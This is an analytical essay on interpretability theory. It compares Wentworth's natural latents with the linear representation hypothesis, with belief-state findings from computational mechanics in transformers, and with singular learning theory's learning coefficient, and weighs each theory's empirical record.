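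Compact summaries can also exist without the exponential form. *KPD is a weak obstruction* drops the assumption of independence and requires only that the order of the data not affect the conclusion. Suppose an instrument gives readings that scatter around zero, and you want to know their typical size *σ*. Each day, an unmeasured condition multiplies all of that day's readings by the same random factor. The sum of a day's squared readings, *S*, still contains all their information about *σ*. But for a common choice of the random factor, *S* enters the log-probability through log(1 + *S*/*cσ*²), where *c* is a constant, and this is not linear in *S*. The example is consistent with Wentworth's theorem, because a single variable that directly affects all the others can make them all exceptions. Such shared causes are common, though, so the exponential form may be less general than he expected.

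Even if every abstraction had the exponential form, a network would not have to represent abstractions as directions in a hidden layer. The theorem describes the probabilities of the data, and a network can give the right probabilities while storing the summary in any form it can decode.

The theorem also does not determine which concepts a network tracks. In the gear example, a log-probability that is linear in speed and temperature is also linear in their sum and difference, so a network could track either pair. The linear representation hypothesis, by contrast, is interesting mainly because the directions correspond to concepts that people recognise.

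Wentworth doesn't claim that linear directions follow from his theory. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, he writes that natural latents reveal much less about how to represent information than about which information to pass on, and he lists "What representations are natural?" as an unsolved problem. Chan, Lang and Jenner had pointed out the same gap two years earlier, and he had agreed with them completely. If his theory had implied linear directions, he could have partly answered both that question and their criticism.

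Linear features were also known before abstraction theory could have predicted them. Researchers reported the "king" and "queen" pattern in 2013, years before Wentworth wrote about abstraction. *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear* cites similar early evidence from networks that generate faces, where moving along one direction in the network's internal space adds sunglasses and moving along another lengthens the hair. Deriving linearity from abstraction theory would have explained a known fact, which has some value but is a weaker test than predicting a new one.

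Wentworth predicted on AXRP that people with the right mathematics could look inside networks and find representations of natural abstractions. Readable features for human concepts fit that prediction and so support the broad hypothesis, but they would have supported it equally well if networks had stored the concepts as curves rather than as linear directions.

### The output layer

A simpler explanation of linearity starts from the way engineers build language models. At its last step, a language model multiplies its final activations *h* by a vector *u* for each token to get a score, then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

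*P*(token *a*) = exp(*u*ₐ · *h*) / Σ exp(*u* · *h*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. For any two tokens *a* and *b*, this gives

log [ *P*(*a*) / *P*(*b*) ] = (*u*ₐ − *u*<sub>b</sub>) · *h*.

Adding a fixed vector to *h* therefore multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" by the same factor in every context. To raise those odds, the model has to move its final activations along the direction that separates the two tokens. Softmax is an exponential family, so by choosing it, engineers built in the form that Wentworth hoped to derive from the structure of the world.

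The softmax explanation is strongest for the last layer and for distinctions that affect the next token. A similar explanation may apply to earlier layers of a transformer, because each layer adds its output to a running total and later layers begin by taking weighted sums of that total. But the face generators also have linear directions, even though they have no output layer that chooses among words. The softmax explanation is therefore incomplete, although it covers the language models that supply most of the evidence.

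### How training produces directions

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) studied how directions form during training. They considered objects with two properties, shape and colour. Among the red objects, they subtracted the network's average activations for circles from those for squares, and they did the same among the blue ones. The cosine between the two differences measures how linear the concept of shape is. A cosine of 1 means that shape has the same direction whatever the colour. They call this cosine "abstraction", a term borrowed from neuroscience, so their "dynamics of abstraction" has no direct connection with Wentworth's theory.

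For a two-layer network without nonlinear units, they solved the course of training exactly. Let *ν* be the strength of the pattern that depends on the combination of shape and colour, divided by the strength of the pattern for shape alone. With *ν*<sub>x</sub> for the inputs and *ν*<sub>y</sub> for the outputs that the network learns to produce, the cosine at the end of training is

*α* = (1 − √(*ν*<sub>x</sub>*ν*<sub>y</sub>)) / (1 + √(*ν*<sub>x</sub>*ν*<sub>y</sub>)).

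Images with *ν*<sub>x</sub> = 0.25 have a cosine of 0.6 before any training. Training a network to name shape and colour separately (*ν*<sub>y</sub> = 0) raises the cosine to 1, while training it to give each of the four combinations its own label (*ν*<sub>y</sub> = 1) lowers it to 0.33. Both sets of labels carry the same information about the objects. The natural latent conditions depend only on information, so they cannot explain the difference.

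The difference matters for anyone who uses linear probes. Yang and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the error rate of a probe trained to classify shape on red objects and tested on blue ones. Under this formula, a probe with a 2.3% error rate at a cosine of 1 would have an error rate of 16% at 0.5 and 50% at 0, other things being equal.

Their exact solution relies on strong simplifications, assuming that the output weights are always optimal for the current activations and that shape and colour satisfy a strict symmetry. But it accounts for why the cosine in a convolutional network trained on rendered shapes rose, fell and then settled well below 1, whereas earlier theories predicted perfectly parallel directions at the end of training. Yang and colleagues also proved that two common kinds of nonlinear unit make directions less parallel, and they report evidence of this in the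 vision model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4. When they removed nonlinearities, probes generalised better.

A defender of abstraction theory could point out that *ν*<sub>x</sub> describes the data, which come from the world. If shape and colour contribute to images purely additively, *ν*<sub>x</sub> is 0 and the cosine reaches 1 whatever the labels are. Natural concepts might be the ones that combine additively. Wentworth's closest result is a method for dividing a summary into parts by checking which parts are natural over which pieces of a system, which separates an electronic circuit into wires and transistors. The method could help to identify the concepts, but nobody has shown that the concepts it identifies contribute additively to the data, so the explanation of linearity still comes from Yang and colleagues.

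### Circles and dense variables

Some features are not single directions. The best-known example is the months, which form a circle in several language models. A circle suits calculations such as finding the month two months after November, because it puts December next to January, whereas a straight line would put them at opposite ends. A commenter on *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* took such results as showing that an account based only on one-dimensional features is incomplete. The commenter also thought it a virtue of the strong hypothesis that its claims are strong enough for evidence to count against them.

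Defenders of linearity can reply that a circle lies in a plane, so the months still occupy a small linear subspace of the network's activation space. This preserves a version of the hypothesis in which features can have more than one dimension, but each month's position within the plane, which a single direction cannot capture, needs a separate explanation.

The theory of natural latents is compatible with circular features, since a circle and a line can both record which of the twelve months it is. But if the theory fits both shapes equally well, finding linear features is not evidence for it.

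Sparse features may also be the wrong place to look for the variables the theory describes. In a thought experiment from the debate over sparse autoencoders, a network draws animals from fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. A dictionary trained on its activations would probably find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", because each is rarely active. The part of the network that does the drawing uses only the fifty numbers, so setting them to suit a unicorn would make it draw one, even if it had never seen one. Temperature and volume, the standard examples of natural latents, resemble the fifty numbers because every gas has some value of each and they can occur in almost any combination. A sparsity penalty discourages variables of this kind.

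Someone in the same debate replied that a language model performs a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. The variables for drawing animals would be inactive while it translated Latin, so they would be sparse across all its tasks. This is a good reason to use sparse dictionaries on language models, but it doesn't guarantee that the dictionary will find "furriness" rather than "giraffe".

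In his plan at the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that sparse features are a common pattern in the environment, but "probably far from a complete catalogue of the relevant types of patterns". He considered the lack of such a catalogue a major barrier to understanding networks, so he evidently did not regard sparse features as the confirmation he had been waiting for.

### Where dictionary learning came from

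In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a dictionary of elements to rebuild small patches of nature photographs, using only a few elements for each patch. After training, the elements resembled short edges at various angles, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. This technique, called sparse coding, is a direct ancestor of the sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to search for linear features in neural networks.

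A second line of work began with circuits research, in which Chris Olah and colleagues traced how units for simple patterns in vision networks combine into units for complex ones. Their own convergence hypothesis concerned circuits as well as the information in them. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues followed this work with small artificial models of superposition. According to *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, those models inspired the series of papers on sparse autoencoders.

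None of these steps needed a theory of natural abstraction. Wentworth worked out natural latents only in late 2023, the same year Bricken and colleagues published their dictionaries. He also complained that many interpretability researchers had not absorbed his view that their task was to match structures in the network to structures in the environment. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on whether minds share abstractions, and doubted that Wentworth's theory had come much closer to a major test in two years.

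Wentworth has since found a possible connection of his own while studying commutative diagrams, in which two routes lead to the same result. For example, you can simulate a gas atom by atom and then calculate its pressure, or summarise it first and predict the pressure from the summary. In the 2025 plan, he says that sparse activations are a surprising approximate solution when he applies such diagrams to neural networks. He gives no derivation there and adds that the diagrams do not directly address how networks represent the world.

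## Comparison with singular learning theory and computational mechanics

Few researchers have tested natural latents on trained networks, but slow progress may be normal for a mathematical theory of learning. Computational mechanics and singular learning theory allow a comparison. Computational mechanics, which began as a study of how well chaotic systems can be predicted, describes what a perfect predictor has to keep track of. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics due mainly to Sumio Watanabe, describes which solutions a model favours as its data grow. Both had their central results by 2009, long before Wentworth wrote about abstraction. But most of their tests on transformers date from 2024 or later, and Wentworth worked out natural latents in late 2023, so researchers have had roughly the same time to test all three on today's networks.

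### Belief states

Computational mechanics treats a sequence of tokens as the output of a hidden Markov model, a machine that emits one token each time it moves between hidden states. A predictor receives only the tokens, so it has to infer which state the machine is in, even if it has an exact model of the machine. The belief state is the list of probabilities that an optimal predictor assigns to the hidden states, given the tokens so far.

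Let *η* be the current belief state, written as a row. Let *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> be the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a machine in state *i* emits token *x* and moves to state *j*. After token *x*, the new belief state is

*η*′ = *ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup> / (*ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup>**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of *x*, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

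Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and then starts again. Its hidden states are the three positions in this cycle, and the predictor starts with a probability of 1/3 for each. Suppose the first token is 0. The predictor multiplies each 1/3 by the probability of getting a 0 from that position:

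- About to emit 0: 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- About to emit 1: 1/3 × 0 = 0
- About to emit a random bit: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

These add up to 1/2, so there is a 2/3 probability that the machine was about to emit 0 and a 1/3 probability that it was about to emit a random bit. The machine has since moved on one position, so the new belief state assigns probability 2/3 to its being about to emit 1, 1/3 to its being about to emit 0, and zero to its being about to emit a random bit. If the next token is also 0, the machine's position becomes certain.

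A belief state can contain more than the probabilities of the next token. The next token has a 50% chance of being 0 at the start, after "10" and after "01". But the token after that has a 50% chance of being 0 at the start, 25% after "10" and 100% after "01". A predictor that stored only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish these three cases and would make worse predictions later.

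### The fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues' main experiment used Mess3, a machine with three hidden states and three tokens. Each state has a different most likely token but can emit any of the three, so a predictor never becomes certain of the state. The possible belief states are points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

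The researchers trained a transformer on Mess3's output, then fitted a linear map from its 64 final-layer activations to the belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal vanished.

The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that each Mess3 belief state is a linear function of the next-token probabilities. A transformer trained to output those probabilities could reproduce the fractal without tracking anything else.

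Shai and colleagues ran a better test on a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states, with an *R*² (share of variance explained) of 0.95. For distances between next-token probabilities, the *R*² was only 0.31. The belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

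Shai and colleagues also cite a network whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand. It predicts this process perfectly without storing the belief states linearly. Computational mechanics therefore specifies what information an optimal predictor needs, but not how a network stores it, and linear storage is a separate empirical finding. Natural latent theory doesn't specify how networks store information either, but researchers have measured this only for the belief states of computational mechanics.

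In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) repeated the Mess3 experiment with 16 small transformers and trained them ten times as long. The error in the recovered belief states fell smoothly, roughly as a power of the number of training steps. But in one run of 100 million steps, the error eventually rose again and then seemed to level off. A transformer of limited size can't compute the exact belief states, so it may end up computing an approximation.

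*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) derives what one such approximation should look like. Each step of Bayesian updating depends on the one before, but a transformer's attention adds up contributions from all earlier tokens at once. Under that restriction, the network can start from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and add a separate correction for each earlier token. This produces a different fractal, which the researchers had found in one-layer transformers just after the attention step. Their formula also gives the attention pattern. In one version of Mess3, each token should receive about 55% as much attention as the token after it, and the trained network followed this closely.

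### Five processes at once

Most real data come from many processes running at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small processes in parallel, three of them versions of Mess3, and combined their outputs into a single token with 432 possible values. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five parts.

The belief state for each part consists of three numbers, two of which can vary freely. A network could track every combination of the five parts, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions. It could also keep a separate belief state for each part, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions and loses no information if the parts are independent.

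After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. By the same measure, separate tracking should need 10 dimensions and joint tracking 135. The main network had only 120 activations per layer, too few for joint tracking, but networks with 480 gave similar results. The directions for the five parts were also nearly at right angles to one another.

The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This made the best beliefs about the five parts depend on one another, so tracking each part separately no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and added more only later. When 20% of the tokens were random, the networks stayed close to ten dimensions.

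Narrow recurrent networks of the simplest kind closely matched the transformers, but in wider ones the variance was spread over more dimensions. All the recurrent networks contained a linear representation of each of the five parts.

Of all the work on belief states, this comes closest to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the networks separated parts that nobody had labelled for them. It is also a sharper test than a similarity score, because the measurement clearly favoured one of two candidate numbers. However, the researchers themselves had built in the parts. And because each part's belief state corresponds exactly to the probabilities of its next output, the experiment doesn't show whether networks also separate information that matters only later.

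### Belief states in language models

Balcells and colleagues tested the theory on six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 20,000-letter strings generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. Most of these processes were new, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best *R*² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process.

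The researchers also changed the activations at the last ten letters so that they represented a different belief state. The models' predictions shifted to match it, whereas inserting a random belief state didn't produce the intended predictions.

The high *R*² values are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because probes also did surprisingly well on activations from strings in which each letter depended on at most the one before. Part of each score therefore comes from general properties of the activations. The difference between the two kinds of string is better evidence, and it was larger where the theory implied it should be. The team had also selected processes that the models could predict well, and the smallest model gave weaker results. Still, several models recovered a variable that the researchers had derived from the process alone and that is unlikely to have come from human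 writing.

Ordinary text is much harder, because nobody knows which hidden process generates it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched a 9-billion-weight Gemma model for groups of features that might together encode a belief state. If they do, the full set of probabilities should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group. Of 13 candidate groups, five passed this test on at least one of two samples. Levinson reports that none of the three random control groups passed, but mentions one that did in a caption.

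The result of changing the activations also supported the interpretation, but in only one group. That group's three corners seemed to correspond to the first, second and third person in grammar, but the language model that judged the results couldn't reliably recognise the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) takes an intermediate approach by adding a hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. While a language model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight feature directions, which were arranged in a ring, and switched only between neighbours. He then trained a network with 110 million weights on the text. A probe recovered the belief states with an *R*² of 0.49, compared with 0.41 for a control network trained on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven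 directions. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current direction, and only the difference of 0.08 suggests that the network had learned the rule for switching.

### Why a belief state is usually not a natural latent

The cycle of 0, 1 and a random bit also has an exact natural latent. Let *X*₁ be the last three tokens and *X*₂ the next three. Each of the six possible three-token strings can come from only one position in the cycle, so either observable determines the current position. Once the position is known, the remaining random bits are independent. The position therefore meets both conditions with no error, and it contains log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Three tokens are also enough for an optimal predictor to determine the position, so here the belief state and the natural latent match.

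In Mess3, the belief state is not an exact natural latent of the past and future. A belief state always mediates between the two, because it contains everything the past reveals about the future. But it fails the redundancy condition, because it can't be recovered from the future alone. For example, later tokens can't show whether the earlier ones made a hidden state 60% or 70% likely. No other variable is an exact natural latent either, since any past can precede any future in Mess3.

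If networks reliably share belief states, they share variables that violate Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, which would be evidence against the theory but not against the theorem. However, the six language models all process text from left to right, so they split it into past and future in the same way. The belief states of a model that processed text backwards would depend on the later tokens, and need not translate into those of the six models.

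### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights can give the same outputs. For example, if a model's predictions depend only on the sum of its two weights, *u* and *v*, increasing *u* and decreasing *v* by the same amount doesn't change them. If the model's loss is (*u* + *v*)², the settings with a loss below *ε* form a strip whose width, and therefore area, shrinks like *ε*<sup>1/2</sup> as *ε* shrinks.

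In general, the volume of settings within *ε* of the lowest loss shrinks roughly as *ε*<sup>*λ*</sup>, where *λ* is the learning coefficient. If a model has *d* weights and the loss rises as the square of the distance in every direction from the minimum, *λ* is *d*/2. Twice *λ* can therefore be read as the number of effective parameters. The model with two weights has a *λ* of 1/2, or one effective parameter. The number need not be whole, because a direction in which the loss rises only as the fourth power adds 1/4 to *λ*, or half a parameter. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) extends the definition to the neighbourhood of one solution, so it can be applied to a particular trained network.

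Watanabe's free-energy formula, which *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) applies to models of sequences, connects *λ* to learning. For a solution with average loss *L* and *n* training examples, the free energy is approximately

*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*,

with natural logarithms. A Bayesian learner gives each region of weights a probability proportional to e<sup>−*F*</sup>, so it prefers a low loss and a low *λ*. The first term grows faster, so accuracy wins in the end.

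Suppose one solution has a loss that is lower by 0.001 but a *λ* of 50, while a simpler solution has a *λ* of 10. The accurate solution gains 0.001*n* and pays an extra 40 log *n*:

| Examples | Gain from lower loss | Cost of higher *λ* | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 461 | Simpler |
| 527,000 | 527 | 527 | Neither |
| 540,000 | 540 | 528 | More accurate |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 553 | More accurate |

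The switch is abrupt. At 540,000 examples, only about 2.5% beyond the break-even point, the more accurate solution is roughly 170,000 times as probable as the other. This assumes the terms the formula leaves out are about the same for both solutions.

### Measurements of the coefficient

Mathematicians have calculated *λ* exactly for some simple models, including linear networks of any depth. For other networks, researchers estimate it by sampling weight settings near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises on average. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that the usual sampling method has no known guarantee of convergence.

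The measurements nevertheless cover a wide range of networks. In small transformers, changes in the estimate mark stages of learning, and separate estimates for attention heads distinguish their roles. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses *λ* to study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and generalises only much later. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that other groups have applied *λ* and related measures to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and to a 9-billion-weight model that scores other models' answers.

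Researchers had no independently identified mechanism in models of that size to compare the estimates with until Ji and colleagues used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit that Pythia-1B uses to predict closing brackets. At all 154 saved checkpoints from training, they compared the geometry of the loss around each of the model's 144 components with the effect of removing that component.

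The two changed together moderately, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. But this figure is for the Fisher trace, an ordinary measure of how steeply the loss curves upwards that doesn't require singular learning theory. Most of the agreement also came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to *λ*, was more specific to individual components, but it didn't follow the growth of a circuit component that had already formed.

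Ji and colleagues also found a fault in the usual estimates at this scale. With standard settings, the sampling moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the trained network. When they restricted the sampling to preserve the predictions, the result reflected only the starting assumptions. Researchers therefore can't simply read earlier estimates for large models as counts of effective parameters, though those estimates may contain useful information.

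### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights. Real training uses gradient descent, which improves one setting step by step. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) lists Bayesian learning and gradient descent as different ways of learning and calls the Bayesian one the best understood for models of this kind.

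In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth calls singular learning theory, or something like it, "probably a necessary foundational tool", but notes that it doesn't explain how networks represent their environment. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a Bayesian learner misses much of what makes a solution learnable. Suppose a solution requires 20 switches to be in the right position, and the loss doesn't improve until all of them are. A learner that tries combinations blindly may have to try all 2²⁰, or about a million. If the loss instead falls each time a group of five switches is set correctly, the learner needs at most 4 × 2⁵ = 128 tries. The finished solution has the same loss and the same *λ* in both cases, so the free-energy formula gives both the same value, but gradient descent might find only the second.

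*Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to narrow this gap by relating gradient descent to the Bayesian theory. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey written to recruit mathematicians, still describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning but not directly applicable to gradient descent, and calls its validation preliminary.

Despite this objection, researchers can still measure the coefficient *λ* of a solution, because its definition doesn't depend on how the network was trained. But they can't assume that a network will switch solutions at 527,000 examples. They also can't assume that a jump in *λ* during training is the kind of switch the formula describes, because the formula describes a Bayesian learner receiving more data, while training increases the number of steps.

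### The three theories on the same questions

| Question | Natural latents | Computational mechanics | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it predict a quantity in advance? | Only loosely, for chunks of digit images | Yes, including the fractal and the count of ten dimensions | Yes for some simple models, but not for language models |
| Have researchers measured it in a trained network? | No published figures for both errors | Yes | Yes, but with unreliable estimates |
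| Has it gone beyond toys? | Attempts on photographs failed | Partly, with artificial processes in real language models | Yes, in models of up to 9 billion weights |
| Have outsiders replicated the results? | No | Yes, in small networks | Partly |
| Has it proved useful? | No | Not yet | Early attempts only |

Computational mechanics has the best record on prediction. Its researchers can calculate the belief states before they look at a network, so a poor fit would count against their theory. Singular learning theory has been applied to large models more often, but its researchers usually measure *λ* first and interpret it afterwards. They may interpret a rise in *λ* during training as the formation of a new mechanism and a fall as a simplification. These interpretations are hard to refute without independent evidence like Ji and colleagues' bracket circuit.

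The number of papers makes the results seem more independent than they are. Shai and Riechers belong to Simplex, a research group that also took part in the work on language models and supported Levinson's search. Farrugia-Roberts at Oxford and Jerpelea at Columbia provide better outside checks. Farrugia-Roberts confirmed the original pattern in small transformers, and Jerpelea found a weaker version of it in more realistic text. Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested singular learning theory's link to mechanisms but didn't repeat an earlier measurement.

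None of the three has produced a widely used tool. *Patterning* (2026) takes a step in that direction by using *λ* and related measurements to choose training data, in order to influence which of several equally accurate solutions a network learns. Wentworth and Lorell's image editor failed, but it was at least as ambitious because it had to satisfy users. Its failure therefore doesn't put natural latents far behind in producing tools, though they are much further behind in measurement.

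### Whether abstraction theory asks a harder question

A defender of natural latents could call the comparison unfair because singular learning theory is about networks and how they learn, whereas Wentworth's territory-first work is about which variables exist in the world, regardless of the observer. His work may therefore take longer to produce a number that anyone can check in a network.

This works as a reply to singular learning theory but less well for computational mechanics, which also starts outside the network. Many different machines can generate the same sequence of tokens, but every optimal predictor has to distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures. This form of convergence follows from the process alone. Shai and colleagues therefore had a precise pattern to look for, even though they also worked from the world to the network.

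But they had the advantage of having written the hidden process themselves. Where researchers don't know the process, as in Levinson's search, computational mechanics has produced one convincing candidate out of 13. Natural latents are supposed to help with this problem, since their conditions apply to parts of the data and don't require a known machine.

Abstraction is also about what information a mind can leave out. A belief state keeps everything relevant to predicting the future, and Shai and colleagues expect that a complete belief state for ordinary language would need more dimensions than a network has. If so, the network must discard some information, and computational mechanics doesn't yet specify which. Natural latents are one proposed answer, since they contain only information that appears in many places.

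The defence therefore explains the lack of good results for photographs, but not the lack of them for simple artificial worlds, where researchers can calculate both errors exactly, train a network in an afternoon and check what it represents.

Balcells and colleagues' experiment could be adapted into such a test. Suppose a researcher picks one of their 40 processes at random for each prompt and splits the prompt into two halves of 10,000 letters. If the processes differ enough, she can identify the process from either half, so its identity has almost no redundancy error. Once the process is known, the halves share only information about its hidden state at the boundary. For a process with three states, that is at most 1.58 bits, and a gap of a few hundred letters between the halves would remove most of it. A constant would have a mediation error of at least log₂ 40, or 5.3 bits. The identity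 of the process is therefore a good natural latent, while the belief state at any one letter is not.

She could then compare networks that read such strings forwards with networks that read them backwards, as in the earlier proposal for halved passages of text. Both theories imply that every good predictor must infer which process generated the string. Natural latent theory also guarantees that this variable translates between the two groups, but not that the belief states do. If the identity of the process translated well and the belief states didn't, the redundancy condition would have singled out something that computational mechanics alone does not. If both translated equally well, the condition would have added nothing in this case.
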